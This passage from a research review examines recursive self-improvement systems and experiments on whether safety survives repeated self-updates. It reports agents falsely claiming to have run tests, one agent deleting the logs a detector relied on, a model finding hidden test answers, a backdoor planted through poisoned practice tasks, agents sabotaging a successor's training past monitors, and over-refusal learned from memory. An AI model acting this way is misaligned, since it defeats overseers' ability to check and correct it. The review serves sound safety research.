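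In a comparison on 60 SWE-bench problems, every method began with an agent that solved 24. Each method was allowed up to 800 test attempts, but the Self-Improving Coding Agent ran into repeated errors after 360. Its best agent solved 30 problems, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved 32 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's solved 34. The two-problem lead is weak evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine is a better method. Its saving in computation is more convincing, since it used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

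A longer run used all 500 problems, 8,000 attempts and a different starting agent. The system's rule for creating agents allows about 220 agents in 8,000 attempts, compared with about 55 in the shorter run. The score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. It also rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent on problems from a related benchmark that the search had never used, so the improvement was not limited to the test set.

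Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect information about how well each agent's descendants would do could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has only rough estimates from past tests, so it doesn't have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

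### Editing the procedure for making improvements

A Darwin Gödel Machine agent can rewrite its tools, but it can't change the procedure that decides what to improve, which people designed for coding. Getting better at coding can also help an agent modify itself, because editing an agent is a coding task, whereas getting better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily help.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. At the start, the meta agent receives little more than the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

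Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the median. In 80 rounds on Polyglot, the score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. They then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot:

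| Version | Predicting paper decisions | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent throughout | 0% | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 59% | 0.348 |

The starting score of zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing this. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant on either task, so the editable procedure seems to have done about as well as one that people had adapted for the purpose.

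Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested directly whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements. They took meta agents from the earlier runs, prevented them from changing further, and gave each one 50 rounds to improve an agent at a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. With the original meta agent and task agent, the median gain in accuracy was zero. Replacing only the task agent with one from an earlier run gave a gain of 10 percentage points, while replacing only the meta agent gave a gain of 62 points.

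This is close to the controlled comparison that Liu and colleagues asked for, since the same starting task agent improved much more with one updater than with another. The transferred meta agents had built tools for tracking scores and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. According to one stored note, a change to the paper reviewer had gone too far, and the reviewer now accepted 94 per cent of papers.

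But the experience helped the system more at the start than at the end. When the meta agents could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 64 per cent accuracy and the original ones 61 per cent, not a significant difference. The agents in this experiment also began by giving answers in the wrong format, so a meta agent that had already learned to fix that problem could easily improve their scores early on.

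### A model that writes its own training data

All these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that changes them. In its main experiment, the model reads a short passage and writes a list of facts that follow from it. Training on this list changes the model's weights. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

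The model writes five sets of notes for each passage, and the system tests each set separately. It then trains the model to write more notes like the ones that led to the best answers. A round covers 50 passages. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues compared several kinds of training text for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
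| The passage and the model's notes, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's notes after two rounds | 47.0% |

The model had therefore learned to produce training data that helped it at least as much as GPT-4.1's did. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues suggest that the model had quickly settled on a good style, which broke each passage into simple facts. When they updated the model on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

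SEAL has much less freedom than the phrase "changes its own weights" suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that the model can choose only the training data and some training settings, and a fixed rule turns these into new weights. People supply the passages and the questions.

### Which systems are recursive

The four systems meet the strict definition of Pu and colleagues, which requires a system to revise its own updater, to different degrees:

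| System | What it can change | What people keep fixed | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and workflow | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and the procedure for deciding what to improve | Partly |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and workflow | The model, the tests and the rules for choosing agents | Partly |
| Hyperagents | Its tools, prompts and workflow, and the procedure for proposing changes | The model, the tests and the choice of parents | Yes |
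| SEAL | Its weights, through training data and settings | The training rule, the reward, the passages and the questions | No |

The Darwin and Huxley machines are borderline cases of recursive self-improvement. A modified agent writes the next modification, so part of the updater changes. But their tests measure only how well agents solve coding problems, and a change can pass without making the agent better at self-modification. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that whether the Self-Improving Coding Agent counts as recursive depends on how its changes affect later updates.

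Hyperagents have the strongest claim to self-improvement, because the meta agent rewrites itself and the experiment with mathematics grading measured the effect. SEAL learns which data to train on, which Pu and colleagues would call a change to its inductive bias, but the rule it uses to learn this stays the same. SEAL could still count as strong self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, since the same model writes the notes and learns from them.

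None of the four systems can change its own tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets a system search for better evaluators as well as better agents. The system installs a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator. This check, which the system can't control, is meant to stop the standard from drifting.

### Whether the gains continue

The evidence so far mostly suggests that gains come early and then shrink. SEAL's gains shrank after two rounds. In the mathematics task, experienced meta agents that couldn't change any further reached 63 per cent accuracy in 50 rounds, while those that kept modifying themselves for 200 rounds reached only 64 per cent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving in a longer run.

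*CoEvoBench* (2026) studies AI researchers that can change both an agent's scaffold and its model's weights. In 25 of the 28 runs that produced an improvement, the first gain was the largest. In a longer stretch of development after the first success, only two more candidates beat the previous best. Both times, the AI researcher had revised the scaffold and then retrained the model to work with it. Systems that keep the weights fixed can't combine changes this way, so they may stop improving sooner than necessary.

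Gains can accelerate only if an improved agent is better at making further improvements than the agent that produced it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests this with an "ignition test", in which two agents improved identical copies of a research agent. One was designed by people and the other came from an earlier self-improvement run. The self-improved agent brought its copies to roughly their final scores in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-designed agent. But there were only three runs of each, and the paper describes the result as inconclusive.

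Some levelling off is inevitable in any experiment that uses a score with a maximum. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proves that total future gains can't exceed the gap between the current score and the maximum. An agent that starts at 20 per cent and gains at least 1 percentage point a round can continue for at most 80 rounds. This limits the score but not necessarily the agent's ability, so a flat curve near the top of a benchmark is weak evidence that self-improvement has run out. Shrinking gains are more informative when the score is still well below the maximum, as it was with SEAL.

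Some of the gains may also come from spending more on each problem. An agent that makes several attempts and picks the best will usually score higher, but people could get the same benefit by running the original agent several times. *Dalek* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Wang et al., which found that automatic improvement of scaffolds didn't consistently beat this simpler approach on the same budget. Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that their better agents cost more to run, but they also found that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

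These results may not hold for stronger models. *Dalek* also describes an earlier system called STOP, a program that improves other programs and then itself. STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes, and a current model might find improvements that it missed.

### Better scaffolds and better models

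Replacing the language model can raise an agent's score more than many rounds of self-modification. On the full Polyglot benchmark, 80 rounds raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's score with OpenAI's o3-mini to 30.7 per cent. The unmodified starting agent scored 32.0 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35.6 per cent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scaffold from those 80 rounds added little more than 1 point to either score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat these gains as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but gains this small are weak evidence.

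The SWE-bench results are much better evidence for the value of a scaffold. The starting agent scored 19 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20 per cent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the improved scaffold, the newer model scored 59.5 per cent and the older one 50.0. A stronger model may therefore need a better scaffold before it shows an advantage, and self-modification can produce that scaffold.

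These experiments show that an AI system can raise its test scores by editing its own code, and that some of the improvements work on new problems. They don't show that a model can design a better model, which then designs a better one, and so on without end. SEAL makes small adjustments to an existing model, and the other three systems depend on people to supply any new model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

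Much of the difference comes from the money and time each round takes. Testing a new scaffold on 60 SWE-bench problems cost Zhang, Hu and colleagues about $350, so they could afford to try dozens of changes and discard the failures. They suggest that a future system could rewrite its own training program, but they left this out because training a large model takes so much computing power. At three months per training run, 80 rounds in sequence would take 20 years. A system that designed its own successors would have to find good changes in far fewer rounds, or learn to predict from small models which changes would work in large ones.

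## Experiments on whether safety survives repeated updates

An experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how a system can improve its score on a safety test without becoming safer. The system's agents sometimes reported using a tool when they hadn't, for instance by claiming that code had passed tests they never ran. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this fault and used a hidden detector to look for false reports in the agents' logs. According to Pu and colleagues, one agent removed the logging that the detector needed. The detector could no longer find the false reports, but the agent had not fixed the fault.

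The agent could edit the evidence the detector relied on, even though it couldn't edit the detector itself. Preventing a system from editing a gate therefore isn't enough if the system controls the logs or files the gate reads.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found a different gap in Hyperagents. The developers had hidden the tests and reference answers for its coding problems, but copies remained in the project's stored history, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes looked them up. Roesner and Kohno fixed this in their own copy and told the developers, who confirmed the problem. The older models the developers had used on these problems may never have exploited the gap, which suggests that a test secure against one model may not be secure against a more capable successor.

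### A flaw learned from poisoned tasks

Roesner and Kohno mainly wanted to know whether an attacker could plant a lasting flaw in a self-modifying agent without touching its code. In 1984, Ken Thompson had described a similar attack on a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. A corrupted compiler could add a backdoor to other programs and to new versions of itself, so recompiling clean source code wouldn't remove it. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the attacker controlled only the practice tasks that an agent used to improve itself.

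The tasks involved fetching data from websites. A program should normally check that it has reached the right website, because otherwise someone could intercept the connection. Agents could pass the poisoned tasks only by skipping this check, but they could pass a clean version of the tasks with the check in place.

Within five rounds on the poisoned tasks, Hyperagents had given its task agent a standing instruction to skip the check. Roesner and Kohno then set the agent ten ordinary tasks, with three attempts at each. Nothing in these tasks called for skipping the check. They ran the same experiment on two other systems:

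| System and model | Rounds | Insecure programs after poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Qwen3.5 | 4 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 30 of 30 in one run | No clean run |
| Altered Darwin Gödel Machine, Qwen3.5 | 12 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
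| Altered Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Altered Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0 of 30 in both runs | No clean run |

The agents had learned a rule that made sense for the poisoned tasks and then applied it everywhere. The insecure programs still fetched the right data, so testing whether they worked would not have revealed the problem. The flaw also appeared when fetching data was a small part of a larger job. On five such tasks, both contaminated versions of Hyperagents skipped the check in all 15 attempts.

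The attack didn't always work. The original Darwin Gödel Machine tells its agents to make general improvements instead of fixing particular tasks, and in early trials it produced none of the insecure tools that the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno had to alter that instruction before the attack succeeded. The developers apparently didn't write the instruction for security, but it made the system harder to poison. Sonnet 4.5 also resisted the attack in the altered Darwin Gödel Machine but not in the other two systems, so evidence that a model is safe in one scaffold may not apply to another.

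### Whether further updates remove the flaw

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it continue to evolve on four different sets of tasks. This took about ten more rounds for the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, four for the Self-Improving Coding Agent and five for Hyperagents. The table shows how many of 30 test programs were insecure afterwards:

| Further tasks | Altered Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
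|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks that penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks didn't remove the flaw because an agent could pass them with or without the check. The security benchmark's failure is more worrying because Roesner and Kohno had added a task testing for this flaw. But the task didn't mention a secure connection, so it often failed to trigger the bad instruction. The agent passed about half the time, which put little pressure on it to change.

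Only tasks designed around the known flaw made much difference, and defenders who didn't know about the flaw couldn't have designed them. Given these tasks, Hyperagents deleted the instruction, the Self-Improving Coding Agent kept a version of it for special cases, and the altered Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

These results show that a flaw can persist, but not how often it would, because each figure comes from a single continued run. Even the two zeros are limited evidence. If the 30 attempts were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent, but they may not be independent because they were repeated attempts at just ten tasks.

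The experiment also leaves out the most troubling part of Thompson's attack. As Pu and colleagues point out, the change Roesner and Kohno documented in Hyperagents was to the task agent's instructions. That change doesn't show that the meta agent, which makes the improvements, was corrupted. A corrupted meta agent might put the flaw back after someone removed it.

### Losing safety without an attacker

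An agent can also become less safe through ordinary learning. Gong and colleagues describe agents that build on earlier mistakes, come to value finishing a task above having permission, or remember a successful method but forget the conditions that made it safe. They also cite results from the EAL-Bench benchmark that link unauthorised actions to agents' false memories of having permission.

Pu and colleagues review an experiment by Zhao and others on a web-browsing agent that used GPT-4o. The model's weights stayed fixed over 106 steps, and only the stored experience changed. Memories of completing harmless tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions, while memories of refusing requests made it less likely to do so but also made it refuse more legitimate requests. A safety test that counted only unsafe actions would not have measured the extra refusals.

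In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues studied a wider range of changes. Their agents updated their models, memories, tools or workflows, and safety declined in some cases of each type of update. They also tested some repairs, but Pu and colleagues note that the tests of repairs and of task performance used different set-ups, so the results can't show whether a repaired agent stayed both useful and safe.

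SEABench, another benchmark in Pu and colleagues' survey, compares personal assistants that learn from their tasks with assistants that don't. Some changes that helped with one task led to safety or privacy failures later. The benchmark searches for such failures, so its results don't show how common they would be in normal use.

Repeated attempts to improve ordinary software can also make it less secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-generated code, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6 per cent. The programs weren't part of the AI system, so this wasn't self-modification, but an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, which is also a program, could introduce similar weaknesses.

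Changes that are safe separately may also cause problems together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improving system for detecting fake medical images. In its tenth round, one version accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. The balance between its two kinds of error then reversed, so that it recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes. It didn't recover in the next ten rounds.

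Seven changes can combine in 127 ways, and testing each one separately covers only seven of them. A gate can avoid this problem by testing the whole batch together, or by installing one change at a time and testing the result. But the system in *MedForge-RSI* was later so damaged that it scored near zero with or without any proposed change, and the gate's test could no longer tell good changes from bad ones.

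### Models that approve their own work

Many systems save time and money by using a model to judge its own output. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested what happens when the model also trains on the work it approves. They used four small coding models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection.

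Some runs had no filter. Others used fixed checks, such as whether the code compiled or was too short or repetitive. In the remaining runs, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the best quarter. The table shows the share of problems each model solved on a standard benchmark, using the best filter of each kind:

| Model | At the start | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
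| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model became much worse, whichever filter it used. In the clearest failure, the scores a model gave its own code rose while the code became less correct.

A filter affects training only if some programs score higher than others. Suppose a model comes to rate nearly everything it writes at 0.9 out of 1. Picking the top quarter is then almost the same as picking at random, and the model learns to imitate its own output, including its mistakes. Song and colleagues prove that when all the scores are equal, self-review has the same effect as no review.

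They conclude that stable training of this kind needs checks from outside the model. This is plausible, but their results don't show that such checks are enough, or even that they work better than self-review. In the table, self-review beat the fixed checks for three of the four models. On a second benchmark, two models did best with no review. The fixed checks were also weak, since none tested whether a program gave the right answer.

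The compile check preserved only the property it measured, which was whether programs could run. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, about 90 per cent of the programs it selected could run, compared with 33 per cent without review and 32 per cent with self-review. It needed only about 5,600 candidates to find 5,000 acceptable programs.

### Checks that become less reliable

Checks can fail even when a model does not review itself. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training language models with automatic checks, finds that the harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and exploit it repeatedly. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if a model discovers a kind of wrong answer that always passes, training can stall or performance can collapse.

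The review also reports that learned checks lose accuracy as the model they evaluate changes. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family and most of the tasks were mathematical.

A verifier that works well when developers save it can become misleading later, even if it never changes. Suppose it passes every successful attempt and 5 per cent of failures. If half of all attempts succeed, about 5 per cent of its passes are wrong, but if a later version of the system succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, nearly half are wrong.

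With robots, success is also hard to observe. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, give the example of an automatic check on whether a robot has grasped an object. If the check's sensors miss something, the robot may learn a faulty movement and repeat it on real equipment.

Some robots use internal signals from the network that controls them to score an attempt at a task. *No Free Checker* (2026) warns that these scores measure how familiar or reliable the behaviour seems to the robot, not whether the task succeeded. A bad grasp might therefore score highly if the robot had practised it a thousand times.

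### Evaluators that the system cannot edit

The simplest safeguard is to keep the tests out of the system's control. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Guo and others in which a system could rewrite both its behaviour and its own tests. The system kept scoring well on its own tests while its performance on sealed tests declined. When an external test decided which changes to accept, fewer of the accepted changes made the system worse.

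A partly fixed evaluator may also help. In another experiment that Pu and colleagues review, a system improved its skills and its evaluators together. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points for judging the evaluators, reports passed one measure of quality in almost every case.

But a fixed test can still miss many changes in behaviour. Pu and colleagues report that the tests that come with mini-swe-agent, a coding agent, rejected only 25.3 per cent of revisions that changed the agent's behaviour. A method that searched for better tests raised this to 59.9 per cent, but it also wrongly rejected 4 per cent of revisions that left behaviour unchanged. The improved tests still missed about two in five changes, though many changes in behaviour are harmless.

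Fixed tests also become less useful if the system learns too much about them. *TAME* (2026) proposes keeping separate sets of problems. The system can study one set in full. The gate uses a second set and reveals only whether it has accepted each change. Researchers use a third set once, for a test at the end. *TAME* also judges a gate by the worst loss at any point in a run, because people may be using every accepted version, and an earlier version can do harm even if the final score is good.

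### Separate parts for proposing and judging

The Self-Improving Coding Agent already has a review committee of three copies of a language model, each with different instructions. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the committee approved the insecure changes. With Qwen3.5, all three reviewers supported skipping the website check in every case because this improved the score.

The run with Sonnet 4.5 is more surprising. The component that proposed changes flagged the instruction as bad security practice and suggested narrowing it. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction remained.

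Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer to the Qwen3.5 system, with instructions to veto anything insecure. In the first round, this reviewer allowed the agent to skip the check because the agent would otherwise fail the tests, and half of the solutions to ordinary tasks were insecure. In the second round, it required the check, and all the solutions were secure. The extra reviewer helped, but two rounds can't show that it would keep requiring the check. A program that blocked every change of this kind, whatever the effect on the score, would be more dependable for known flaws.

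Using a different model as the reviewer may not be enough either. Pu and colleagues report that some attempts by research agents to cheat an evaluation got past reviewers from outside the original panel. They also describe RSI Control Arena, in which agents try to sabotage the training of a successor while doing their assigned task well. Some agents succeeded. Monitors caught more of the sabotage when they could read the agents' reasoning, but they still missed some.

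People may be better judges in some cases. Roesner and Kohno cite an experiment by Shi and others in which limited supervision greatly reduced the loss of safety during self-improvement. But the supervision came from simulated people, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well real reviewers would cope with fatigue or a large volume of proposals.

### Held-out safety tests and measures of drift

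A system called ReSI uses safety tests to choose its next version. According to Pu and colleagues, it considers only candidates that still help with harmless requests and follow instructions well enough, and picks the one with the largest gain in safety. It compares each candidate with the original model, so small losses of helpfulness can't build up unnoticed from round to round. The researchers tested it on four models and included attacks that weren't used in training. But each model went through only one to three accepted rounds.

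*SAHOO* (2026) tries to detect gradual change more directly. It calculates a "Goal Drift Index" from changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern of a system's output. It also checks set constraints after each update and estimates when further updates become risky. In tests on three types of task, the system improved while its measured alignment stayed stable.

Such an index could give a useful warning, but changes in output are an imperfect measure of changes in goals. A system might start writing in a new style and remain safe, or its output might change only by one short command that deletes someone's files. The constraints in *SAHOO* are simple pass-or-fail conditions, so they can catch that command only if someone has included a condition that covers it. *SAHOO* also leaves open whether a system could learn to fool the index.

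### Going back to an earlier version

If a bad change gets through, developers can try to undo it. *MedForge-RSI* added two safeguards after the failure with seven changes. The first rejects a whole batch if the system's accuracy on real or fake images shifts sharply, and it produced no false rejections in the paper's tests. The second checks that the system without the proposed change still reproduces at least 70 per cent of the predictions known to be correct. If it doesn't, *MedForge-RSI* treats that round's test as unreliable.

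These checks would catch a sudden collapse but not a slow decline. A system that lost 1 per cent of its correct predictions each round would take about 36 rounds to fall below 70 per cent. If the baseline for comparison were reset each round, the decline might never trigger the alarm.

Restoring old code may also leave the problem in place. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment called SkillJack, in which an agent turned poisoned experience into a separate skill that could survive after the original record was deleted. A full rollback therefore has to cover memories, skills, tools and tasks in progress. Even then, it can't reverse effects outside the system. As Luo and colleagues note, restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object the robot has broken.

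Another benchmark, EvoUndo, tests whether agents can recover from a single change to their scaffold. Pu and colleagues report that recovery depends partly on whether the agent has information about its current state and the means to describe the repair. Few experiments test whether a repaired system stays repaired once it starts improving again.

### What short experiments can miss

Most of these studies ran for fewer than 20 rounds. If each update had a 1 per cent chance of breaking a safeguard, an experiment with ten updates would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no problem. The studies that found failures are therefore more informative than the ones that didn't, at least about whether failure is possible.

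Many of the models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might recognise an insecure instruction that Sonnet 4.5 accepted. It might also find more gaps in its tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it found the hidden answers. The existing experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

Researchers rarely measure ability, safety and human control in the same run. If 90 per cent of runs keep their abilities, 90 per cent stay safe and 90 per cent remain open to correction, the share that do all three could be from 70 to 90 per cent. Pu and colleagues want researchers to count a run as successful only if it meets every requirement at every scheduled check. A system that leaked private data in round five would fail even if it had stopped by round ten.

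In the small synthetic study by Wang and colleagues, corrections had less and less effect on the system while its visible performance hardly changed, which is a reason to test control directly.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns systems that change their own updaters. Pu and colleagues examined six systems that reuse a changed part of the updater, including Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and found much more evidence about their abilities than about whether they stayed safe and controllable. Even the evidence on ability is often hard to interpret. A review they cite found 26 studies of recursive self-improvement that claimed to improve the improvement procedure, but only four compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point and with the same budget.

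Pu and colleagues propose comparing the safety of the old and new updaters in the same way. Both systems would go through several more updates, with tests that neither could influence. These tests would include attempts to stop the systems, correct them and reverse their changes.

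## Evidence from AI companies and the thresholds they have set

AI companies run a larger and less controlled version of these experiments, in which each model helps people build the next one. Anthropic, the source of much of the public evidence, acknowledges that its models can't yet design their successors on their own, but they do a large and growing share of the work.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

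By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Code volume is a weak measure of progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and writing code is only part of research. People also build things they would once have thought not worth the trouble, such as a web page for watching a single experiment.

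Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that an eightfold rise in code output would raise researchers' total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The estimate uses a standard economic formula and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that their other work doesn't speed up. The result hardly changes if coding is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes.

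The estimated gain in output changes more if the extra code is padded. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the estimate was very uncertain. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase in code to about 4.4 times and the gain in output to about 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but other METR staff disagree with the assumptions. Progress would speed up by less than that, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

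Tests with a fixed goal avoid the problem with counting lines of code. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it for a faster version that still gives correct results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

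Claude has also run a whole research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent of it, using 800 hours of agents' time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

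### METR's investigation

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

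*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the limits of this access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. However, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025, and included models that Anthropic had never released. The dates when each model became available to most employees were among the most useful information, because a model can help build its successor for months before it is released to the public, or even if it is never released.

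| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. The other methods assume a different spread of task difficulty, and most fit the data about equally well. The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

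METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one employee thought hiring had probably contributed most.

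Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to a competitor. But Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the removal made the work harder to verify, and the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Publishing everything might not settle the question either, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

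### What a doubling would imply about researchers

In informal polls that autumn, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure by another route. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and wrote in a personal capacity. The argument has three steps:

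1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' speed-up has to be the square of this, or 4 to 9 times.
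3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

Kwa had calculated that a speed-up of 3.5 times would be enough to double progress, which corresponds roughly to the second step alone. The result depends heavily on the model, as the gap between 3.5 and 10 shows, and just as much on the starting figure. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the second step alone would require researchers to be only twice as fast. The match with the staff's 12 is therefore weak support for either number.

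Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cunningham and colleagues had estimated in September that AI's contribution was still too small for that. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part that would matter most for judging the extrapolation.

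### What people still do

Anthropic says AI still lacks judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model's proposal was rated better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because the test included only cases where the researcher had chosen badly, the results show that Claude improved over time but not that it has better judgement than researchers.

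*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a newer test that makes a fairer comparison, gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests that the best model then needed roughly four times as much compute as the experts.

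TasteVal bears on the dispute about compute. If experiments limit progress, a system that learns more from each one partly removes that limit, even without new chips. But someone other than the system had chosen the eight tasks.

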